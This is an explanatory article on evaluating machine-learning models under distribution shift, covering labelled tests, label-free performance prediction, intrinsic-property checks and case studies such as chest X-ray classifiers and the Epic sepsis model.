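# Assessing model performance under distribution shift: labelled tests, label-free prediction and intrinsic properties

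## What are the three ways to assess a model under distribution shift?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, each pairing an input (such as a chest X-ray) with a label (pneumonia or no pneumonia). Developers commonly measure a model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, on examples held out from the fitting. This accuracy holds for new data that follow the same statistical pattern as those examples, but new data often do not. For example, a hospital may buy different scanners, or the incomes of a lender's applicants may rise. Such a change is called a distribution shift, and it can greatly reduce accuracy.

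The *source distribution* is the one that the training data and ordinary validation data come from, though it is hard to identify for models pretrained on vast web collections. The *target distribution* is the one on which the model will be used and needs to be assessed. Data from a target that differs from the source are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of assessing a model on OOD data by whether the evaluator has labelled data, unlabelled data or no data from the target.

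### Why a held-out sample stops being a valid test

Accuracy on n held-out examples is the average of n scores, each 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the examples are independent draws from the source distribution P, each score's expected value is the model's true accuracy under P, and the average approaches that value as n grows. Using this average to estimate accuracy under the target distribution Q relies on the further assumption that Q = P. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this assumption as the foundation of classic supervised learning, and says it fails when data change over time or place, or when the way of collecting them favoured some cases over others. When it fails, a larger held-out sample makes the estimate of accuracy under P more precise but does not correct for the difference between P and Q.

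Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the gap on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They used the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A neural network trained on images from both the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital scored 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network had not seen any of the test images, so the drop was not overfitting in the ordinary sense. Performance was significantly worse outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons. The other two showed no significant drop, but both used the Indiana images, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real drop could have gone undetected.

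Performance also fell on tissue slides. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification*, AUC dropped by 0.107 and 0.080 for two training strategies at an institution absent from the training data. With only 22 test patients, the difference between the two drops means little, but both are large enough to make the within-institution score a poor guide to performance in use.

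### What can shift

The joint probability of an input X and a label Y factorises in two ways, as P(X) · P(Y | X) and as P(Y) · P(X | Y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses the term in this sense. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a lender in a growing economy, whose applicants have higher incomes than before. This is pure covariate shift only if a given income still carries the same risk of default. If inflation has cancelled out the rise in wages, P(Y | X) has changed too.

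Under *label shift* the labels change in frequency, while the inputs found under each label stay the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but the disease produces the same symptoms. Suppose that 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a cough. When 1% of people are sick, a person with a cough has the disease with probability 0.008/0.107, or about 7%. When 10% are sick, the probability is 0.08/0.17, or about 47%. So P(Y | X) changes here too, but Bayes' theorem gives its new value once the new frequency of the disease is known. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) ties the assumption to tasks in which the label causes the input, such as diagnosing a disease from the symptoms it causes or from an X-ray.

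*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and label. A new loan policy causes it when the same applicant, with unchanged income and history, now gets a different decision. Concept shift is difficult to handle because, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes, the relation has changed in an unknown way and there is no general method for adapting to it.

Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the Mount Sinai and NIH images differed as inputs, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients. The frequency of pneumonia also differed, at 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% in the NIH images. There was concept shift too, because Mount Sinai's labelling rule was more liberal and a radiologist's mention of pneumonia as a possibility was enough for a positive label. According to Yu and colleagues, covariate shift dominates in image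 and text data, whereas concept shift is common in tabular data, where a variable that matters is often missing.

In *subpopulation shift*, a further kind, the source and target contain the same groups in different proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describe both distributions as mixtures of the same component distributions with different weights. They distinguish this from the case in which the target contains a group absent from the source, such as a hospital that contributed no training images. One of their models, which classifies land use from satellite images, was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The lower figure is its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, explain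 that researchers on subpopulation shift care so much about this number because the worst possible reweighting of the groups puts all the weight on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy after the shift, provided that the groups are the right ones and that the model does as well within each of them as before.

### Spurious correlation, confidence and calibration

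A *spurious correlation* is a feature that is associated with the label in the source distribution but may not be in the target. In the pneumonia study, the feature was the hospital. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, and a separate network identified which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

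Zech and colleagues then tested whether networks exploit this. They drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With 5% pneumonia at both, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the spurious correlation raised the held-out score and lowered the score in Indiana. This flaw in held-out testing is more serious than imprecision, because a developer who chose between these two networks by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

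*Confidence* is the probability that a classifier assigns to the answer it gives. A network that assigns a probability of 0.8 to pneumonia and 0.2 to its absence answers "pneumonia" with confidence 0.8. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. A model that is calibrated on the source distribution may not be calibrated on the target. On a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, a calibrated model has a slope of 1. Across the hospitals in the pneumonia study, the slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network from Mount Sinai on NIH images, to 10.4, for a network from NIH on Mount Sinai images.

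### An example with two kinds of scanner

Take an invented classifier for chest X-rays. In the source data 90% of the images come from fixed scanners and 10% from portable ones, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. The classifier is right on 95% of the fixed-scanner images and 65% of the portable ones, so its overall accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 65% = 92%.

A new hospital has 60% fixed and 40% portable images. If accuracy within each group holds, the result there is

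0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 65% = 83%.

Accuracy has dropped by nine points, even though the classifier and its accuracy on each type of image are unchanged. A developer who reported only the 92% would have had no warning of this drop. *Beyond the Training Distribution* warns of a related problem, where a shift can look harmless across the labelled population as a whole but hide large drops in performance in subgroups whose labels are systematically missing.

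*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* found a real gap of this kind when it compared two AI tools on standard and portable X-rays at one hospital. Specificity is the share of unaffected patients whom a tool correctly clears. For airspace disease (lungs partly filled with fluid or other matter), it fell from 94.8% on standard images to 82.1% on portable ones for vendor A, and from 94.4% to 86.1% for vendor B. For fluid around the lungs, vendor B was more accurate on standard images (89.6% against 86.8%), but vendor A was more accurate on portable ones (78.0% against 66.8%). If those figures carried over to other hospitals, vendor B would be the better choice for detecting this fluid only where fewer than a fifth of the images are portable.

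They may not carry over. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that a chest X-ray network could generalise across devices with the same type of response function (roughly, how the detector turns radiation into brightness), but did not find this across devices with different types. "Portable" X-rays at the new hospital may come from a different kind of machine, so the 65% may not hold there.

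### Three kinds of evidence, three questions

An evaluator who has labelled target data can test the model on it directly. Yu and colleagues call this OOD performance testing; a plainer name is *labelled testing*. Suppose radiologists at the new hospital label 400 randomly chosen images and the classifier gets 332 right. Its measured accuracy there is 83%, with a standard error of about two percentage points, and this measurement is valid whatever kind of shift has occurred. The method requires labels, however, and the result applies only to the distribution they came from. Researchers want test sets that stand in for many future targets, and these are harder to design. A random split is enough for an ordinary test, but for an OOD test someone must decide which shift to build in and make sure that no information about the target has leaked into pretraining or the choice of model.

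Often the target data come without labels. In the survey's example, developers have trained a diagnostic system on patients from Beijing and Shanghai and are considering it for hospitals in Guangzhou, which can supply images but no diagnoses. *Label-free prediction* is the attempt to estimate a model's performance on such data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. Given a trained model, a labelled validation set from the source and an unlabelled set from the target, the method must produce either an estimate of the model's performance on the target or a score that correlates positively with it. A buyer can use such a score to see which of several models is likely to do best, but can't tell from the score alone whether that model is good enough.

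In the scanner example, the evaluator reads the scanner type from the image files, counts 60% fixed and 40% portable, and estimates 83% accuracy using the sum above. Sampling error is not the only source of uncertainty, because the estimate also assumes that accuracy on each scanner type stays the same at the new hospital. If the new hospital's portable machines are of another make and the classifier is right on only 50% of their images, the true accuracy is 77%, but the scanner counts are unchanged. More unlabelled images would make the 60:40 estimate more precise but would not test the assumption about accuracy within groups. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Accuracy at the new hospital is identifiable under that assumption. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that meaningful prediction of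 the target's labels is not feasible without some assumption about the shift.

When there are no target data, the remaining option is an *intrinsic-property check*, which measures some property of the model or its source data that is thought to bear on OOD performance. The makers of a self-driving car, for example, have records of past journeys but only a limited idea of the roads, weather and traffic rules to come. The survey lists four such properties: distributional robustness, stability, invariance and flatness. Stability is the easiest to illustrate with the scanner example. Suppose a hospital requires at least 85% accuracy. If a share p of the images is portable and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy is 95 − 30p per cent, which falls to 85% when p is one third. The classifier would therefore still meet the requirement if portable images rose from 10% to 33%.

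This tolerance describes how much change the model could bear, and it doesn't depend on facts about any particular hospital. Somebody still has to judge whether the portable share will stay below a third, and at the new hospital it is 40%. The tolerance also applies only to the kind of change the evaluator thought to vary. A model that can bear many more portable images may still fail when the age of the patients changes modestly.

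### Flagging single inputs is a different task

*OOD detection* has a similar name but a different purpose. Liu and colleagues describe it as identifying and rejecting unfamiliar inputs, for instance so that an expert can deal with them. A detector computes a score for one input, very often the classifier's own confidence, and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to reject that input. A performance assessment instead produces a figure for a whole distribution.

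Neither can replace the other. At the new hospital, accuracy has dropped by nine points, but even a perfect detector would flag nothing because the source data contains both fixed and portable images. A shift can also be harmless. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of their collection, including one on object recognition for driving in different places, because the shifts caused no appreciable loss of performance.

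Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that a detector built on an ordinary classifier is unsound even for detecting foreign inputs. The classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favours one of its known labels over the others, not whether the input is familiar. A network trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. In their tests of 14 image models, detectors that relied on the classifier's outputs accepted on average more than 60% of the foreign inputs, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on outliers improved detection on most of their benchmarks of unseen classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images that the network should have handled.

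Researchers disagree about which images a network should handle. Some hold that a model should cope with every covariate shift and that detectors should look only for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a system should discard its predictions on the latter. If a system rejects some inputs, its accuracy means little without the share it accepts. For example, sending every portable image at the new hospital to a radiologist would raise the classifier's accuracy to 95%, but the classifier would then handle only 60% of the images.

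## How is a model tested on labelled data from a shifted distribution?

In the scanner example, the shift has already happened at the new hospital, so the evaluator only has to sample images there and ask radiologists to label them. A researcher who wants to know how a training method performs under shifts in general must first obtain a shift. Both then fix the model before looking at any target labels, choose a score, and work out how much chance could have changed it.

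### Four ways to obtain a shift

The easiest way to get labelled data from a shifted distribution is to corrupt existing test images. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has long been used to compare image classifiers. ImageNet-C applies noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at several levels of severity. The original labels still apply, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the tester controls both the kind and the strength of the shift. However, the test covers only the corruptions that somebody thought to program. The method also works poorly on tabular data because, as Yu and colleagues point out, it is hard to be sure that the right answer stays the same when an input changes. For example, if a tester raises an applicant's income in a loan dataset, the original label for whether she repaid may no longer be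 correct.

Collecting new data by the original procedure gives a more natural shift, sometimes unintentionally. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

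They split such a drop into three gaps. Write A for accuracy, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the distributions behind them. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(D), arises if years of tuning on the same test images have fitted the models to those images. The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the effect of the shift. The remaining difference comes from random sampling of the new test images, and for 10,000 images it is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence. No one can separate adaptivity from shift for a single model, but comparing a series of models provides some evidence. The latest models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell by 12.5 points and the model with the best original score by 10.7. If tuning had caused the drop, the latest models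 should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to the distribution gap. They could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. Seemingly minor choices about which images to keep can thus change accuracy by ten points, even when the testers are trying to avoid a shift.

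A third source is data that fall into natural groups, some of which the tester withholds from training. Koh and colleagues adapted large existing datasets in this way for WILDS. One of its ten tasks uses product reviews grouped by reviewer, and another involves finding heads of wheat in photographs from different countries. These shifts are real, but the tester can't set their strength and may not know what differs between the groups.

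The last way is to build in a subpopulation shift. In Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, most of the waterbirds in the training data have water behind them and most of the landbirds have land. The test images include many more birds on the wrong background, so a network that has learned to recognise water does badly on them. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, is used in the same way, with hair colour as the label and gender as the correlated feature. Datasets like these are good at exposing a suspected spurious correlation, but they do not reveal one that involves a feature nobody has recorded as an attribute. Yu and colleagues also note that other ways of dividing the data may be harder for a model than the ready-made ones. Most image datasets contain only one kind of shift, and a good score on one kind may not carry over to another.

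### Choosing the model without the target's labels

Besides fitting a model's weights, developers choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that the fitting does not determine, and decide when to stop training. If they use target labels to make these choices, the target is no longer unseen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much this matters using DomainBed, software that compares training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into *domains*, which are sets of images from different sources or in different styles.

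One of the nine methods is plain training, or empirical risk minimisation. It pools the images from all source domains and minimises the average error, ignoring which domain an image came from. The other eight are meant to do better under shift, and most use the domain labels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

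DomainBed tests a model on a domain left out of its training. The dataset PACS has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To test on sketches, the researcher trains on the other three, then repeats this with each domain as the target and averages the four accuracies. Plain training scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, an average of 85.7%. The high accuracy on photographs may be partly due to pretraining on photographs.

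The protocol still leaves open how to choose the hyperparameters when sketches are the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules, each of which picks from 20 random settings:

- *Source validation.* Hold back a fifth of the images in each source domain, pool them, and take the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- *Cross-validation over domains.* For each setting, train three models, each without one of the source domains, and test each on the domain it missed. Take the setting with the best average and retrain on all three. This assumes that source and target domains are draws from one common population of domains.
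- *Target validation.* Take the setting that does best on labelled sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark, since it uses the labels that the test is supposed to withhold.

They ran every combination three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The averages are over all seven datasets.

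| Rule | Plain training, average | Best other method, average | IRM, average | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Cross-validation over domains | 63.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 36.3 |
| Target validation | 68.9 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 70.2 |

Under any one rule, no method beat plain training by more than a point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their plain training did well because they used a larger network than most earlier work, varied the training images heavily and tuned carefully. They allow that the other methods might gain from the same treatment.

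The choice of validation rule made more difference than the choice of method. If a researcher tunes IRM on target data and plain training on source data, IRM appears to win by 2.2 points, 69.2 to 67.0. When both are tuned on target data, IRM leads by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from the tuning. When both are tuned on source data, IRM loses by a point.

The benefit of tuning on target data also varies across the seven datasets, which the averages don't show. For plain training, target validation added an average of 1.9 points over source validation. About half of that came from Colored MNIST and most of the rest from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations. The gain on each of the other five datasets was at most 1.4 points. Colored MNIST is an artificial task in which the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its label to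 a different degree in each domain. With target validation, IRM scored 70.2% on it and plain training 58.5%, but with source validation both scored about 52%. So IRM can find a better solution to this task than plain training does, but a developer can't tell from the source data which settings lead to it.

Tuning can also inflate a score through luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the X-ray classifier at the new hospital, each on 400 images. If every version has a true accuracy of 83% and their mistakes are independent, the best score will on average be about 86.5%. That is above the 85% the hospital requires, even though every version's true accuracy is below it. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. An evaluator can remove it by choosing a version on one part of the target data and scoring it on another, as DomainBed does even under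 target validation. The score is then unbiased for that hospital, but it is no longer evidence of how the developer's method would perform at a hospital whose labels have not been used.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations on eight tabular datasets with natural shifts. According to its 2025 revision, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, which is similar to DomainBed's earlier result. Many of the robust methods are forms of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within some set around the source data. The size and shape of that set mattered less than the underlying type of model and its hyperparameters. Evaluators should therefore still test methods that are designed to be robust.

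### Average or worst-group accuracy

A test set with several groups yields an accuracy for each group, and the evaluator has to decide how to combine these accuracies before seeing them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a simple example in which this decision matters. One model errs on 30% of cases in every domain. Another makes no errors in half of the domains and errs on 50% of cases in the rest. If the domains are of equal size, the second model has the lower average error, 25%, so plain training would choose it, even though in half of the domains it would do no better than chance on a two-way task.

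Most benchmarks report the average over test domains, and those for subpopulation shift emphasize worst-group accuracy. The average is the right figure if the test set contains the groups in the same proportions as the data the model will be used on. Worst-group accuracy is more useful when those proportions are unknown or likely to change, or when good results for other groups would not make up for poor results for one, such as one kind of patient at a hospital. An evaluator can report both without extra work.

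Worst-group accuracy can also guide the choice of hyperparameters, but this normally requires validation data with group labels, which are often missing. Yu and colleagues describe a partial solution from the benchmark in *Change is Hard*, where choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on the worst *class* was quite effective and needed only ordinary labels.

### How precise is the result?

For the 83% that the classifier scored on 400 labelled images in the scanner example, the standard error, if the images are independent draws, is

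√(0.83 × 0.17 / 400) = 0.0188,

or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is 83% plus or minus 3.7 points, or roughly 79% to 87%. The source accuracy of 92% lies well outside it, so the drop is real. The hospital's requirement of 85% lies inside it. The test therefore establishes that the classifier does worse here than at home, but not that it fails the requirement.

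The figures for the two scanner types rest on fewer images. If 240 of the images are fixed and 160 portable, and the classifier gets 228 and 104 of them right, the results are

- fixed: 95% plus or minus 2.8 points;
- portable: 65% plus or minus 7.4 points.

A smaller sample widens an interval, but an accuracy close to 100% narrows it, which is why the fixed-scanner figure is the most precise of the three. If the classifier were right on 83% of both types, the intervals would be 4.8 points either way for fixed scanners and 5.8 for portable ones, both wider than the overall interval. The group on which a model does worst usually has a wider interval, because it tends to be small and its accuracy is further from 100%. To know the portable accuracy to within 3.7 points, the hospital would need about 640 portable images, which it could get from a random sample of about 1,600 images.

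Reporting the worst of many groups biases the result downward. Suppose the 400 images fall into ten groups of 40 and the classifier's true accuracy is 83% in each. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will then be about 74% on average, by chance. When groups are small, a low worst-group score is a reason to collect more images of that group, but it is not enough to show that the model is weak there.

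All of these intervals assume that the images are independent, but predictions on several X-rays of one patient tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where each of 200 patients has two images and the model gets both right or both wrong, the overall interval would be 5.2 points either way.

### Splitting a drop into changed inputs and a changed label relation

How to fix a drop in performance depends on its cause. If hard cases have merely become more common, retraining on the old data with more weight on those cases may be enough. If the relationship between input and label has changed, the old labels may be misleading and new ones may be needed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) for dividing the drop between these causes.

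Only for inputs that occur in both source and target can anyone compare how the model fares in the two. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which puts most weight on inputs common to both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input x in the source P and the target Q, its frequency in S is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on source examples with input x, and R_Q(x) its average error on target examples with the same input. With E_S for an average over inputs drawn from S, and E_P and E_Q likewise, the rise in error is

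E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The three brackets correspond to three changes made one after another. The first change moves from the source's inputs to the shared ones under the source's label relation, and measures the harm from familiar but hard cases becoming more common. The second replaces the source's label relation with the target's while keeping the shared inputs, and measures the harm from concept shift. The third moves from the shared inputs to the target's, and measures the harm from cases that were rare or absent in the source.

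Cai and colleagues cannot sample from S directly, so they reweight the examples they have. They train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. When there are equal numbers of each, they weight each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. Inputs that the classifier correctly identifies with near certainty get a weight near zero. The weighted averages of the model's errors estimate the two terms for S, and ordinary averages estimate the other two.

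Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they already knew. In one test, a model used census data to predict whether a person had a job, and it was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had withheld each person's level of education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The method correctly attributed most of the drop, 6.3 points, to a changed relation between inputs and label. It attributed 0.8 points to hard cases being more common and 1.4 to unfamiliar cases, with standard errors of about one point or less for all three. When they put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

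In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to people of all ages. Unfamiliar cases accounted for 17.2 points of the 17.4-point drop in accuracy, and retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only over-represented in the training data, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, with no new data needed.

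In the scanner example, let x be just the type of scanner. Fixed scanners produce 90% of the source images and 60% of the target images, so they produce about 82% of S. If accuracy within each type stays the same, the nine-point drop splits into 2.5 points for hard cases becoming more common, none for a changed label relation and 6.5 for unfamiliar cases. If instead the classifier is right on only 50% of the new hospital's portable images, its overall accuracy there is 77%, and the drop of 15 points splits into 2.5, 2.7 and 9.8. Accuracy on portable images has then fallen by 15 points, which lowers overall accuracy at the new hospital by six points because 40% of its images are portable. The middle term is only 2.7 because it is measured on S, where 18% are portable. A small middle term therefore does not prove that the label relation has barely changed. Cai and colleagues also warn that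 the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

The split also depends on how the evaluator describes the inputs. If the description includes only scanner type, the middle term includes any change within a type, whether in the images or in how they relate to the label. Cai and colleagues saw this dependence with satellite images, which they described by the features a network had learned. For a network with plain training, the 7.4-point drop came entirely from changed inputs. A second network had learned features that look alike in source and target. Its drop was almost as large, at 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those points came from a change in the relation between features and label.

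The method needs labels from the target distribution, so it can only explain a drop that a test has already measured. It compares only two distributions at a time and works for average error, not worst-group accuracy. It also fails if the source and target have no inputs in common.

The missing level of education in the census example illustrates why concept shift is common in tabular data. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, WHYSHIFT, draws on taxi journeys, road accidents and census records. They examined 172 pairs of source and target and found that concept shift was the most prevalent kind of shift, whereas machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift. This is a strong reason for anyone who runs a model on tabular data to collect labels, since comparing inputs alone would miss concept shift.

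### What if the labels or the sample are wrong?

A labelled test assumes the labels are right and the sample represents the target, but either assumption can fail. Suppose the radiologists mislabel 5% of the images, independently of the classifier's mistakes. A classifier with a true accuracy of 83% would then score 0.83 × 95% + 0.17 × 5%, or about 80%. This error of about 3 percentage points is nearly as large as the sampling error from 400 images, and labelling more images at the same standard would not reduce it. If the labellers tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier, the score is too high instead.

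An unrepresentative sample can be just as misleading. If staff at the new hospital pick images that are easy to retrieve, and 75% of them come from fixed scanners, the expected accuracy on the sample is 87.5%. The classifier would appear to meet the 85% requirement, though its accuracy on the hospital's actual mix is 83%.

Both assumptions mattered in a well-known test of a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, in 7% of which the patient developed sepsis. The AUC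 was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documentation, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. With some 2,500 cases of sepsis, the sampling error of the AUC is only about 0.01 either way, if the stays are independent. But the two AUCs also relied on different labels. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Because both the hospital and the definition of sepsis changed, we can't tell from the two AUCs alone how much of the drop came from each. If the researchers' definition is the clinically meaningful one, 0.63 is still the relevant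 figure for a doctor in Michigan, whatever caused the drop.

Michigan Medicine's result is less certain to apply at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found a pooled AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70), which supports the finding that Epic's range was too high. But nearly all of the variation between the results (99.7%) reflected real differences, not sampling error. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external results for the model have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients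 with several conditions. A hospital unlike Michigan Medicine therefore could not rely on either Michigan's result or Epic's.

Epic has since released a second version, which trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a marked improvement, but its performance varied greatly between institutions and many of its alarms were false. A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms when the condition is rare. If 7% of patients have sepsis, and a model catches 80% of them while raising a false alarm for 20% of the others, only 23% of its alarms are correct. The study advises hospitals that adopt the model to validate it on their own patients.

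## Does a good score on one shifted test set predict scores on others?

A labelled test measures performance on only one target, and the sepsis model's varied record shows that a score from one hospital may be a poor guide to performance at the next. Labelling a new sample for every target is expensive. If models that do well on one distribution also did well on others, a developer could instead choose a model by its score on the source, or on a single shifted test set, and expect it to remain a good choice elsewhere.

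### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that scores on different distributions often rise together. For each pair of source and target distributions, they trained many models on the source, tested them on held-out data from both, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The models, more than 3,000 in all, ranged from logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. For many pairs, the points lay close to a straight line.

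The line is clearest after a *probit transform* of both axes. This replaces each accuracy a with its probit, Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2. A straight line in ordinary percentages would have to stop or bend near the 100% limit, but probits have no upper limit.

R² is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, R² was between 0.991 and 0.997 on four other photograph collections. For ImageNet models, R² was 0.996 on ImageNetV2. It was 0.984 on satellite images from later years, where each model's score was its accuracy in its worst region. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moved the model along the same line.

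Older theory only bounded the gap between source and target accuracy, using a bound that depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Under such a bound, the model with the best source accuracy could still have the worst target accuracy. The observed lines are much more informative, even though most models lose accuracy on the target.

Pretraining can change the line, so an evaluator can't assume that a line fitted to one kind of model applies to another. When Miller and colleagues further trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on the source, the results stayed on the original line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. The fit was also looser on the wildlife photographs, with an R² of 0.881 for the pretrained networks and 0.536 for the others.

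### Why would the points form a line?

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation for a simple case with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. In the source, the inputs of class y are normally distributed around yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, predicts the sign of θ·x. Its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

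In the target, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. The probit of the classifier's target accuracy is then

(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

The first term is the source probit multiplied by α/γ. This factor is the same for every classifier, so the term gives a straight line. The second term is a classifier's deviation from that line. When the dimension d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, so the deviations shrink as d grows. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% source accuracy scores about 92% on the target, and one with 84.1% scores about 76%.

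This argument requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear relationship can fail if an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the models, or if pretraining data contain information about the shift. A reversed spurious correlation also violates independence. If background colour helps to separate the classes in the source and the target reverses that association, the shift acts on a feature that the classifiers have learned to use, so its direction is not random. The classifiers that rely on this feature most lose the most accuracy.

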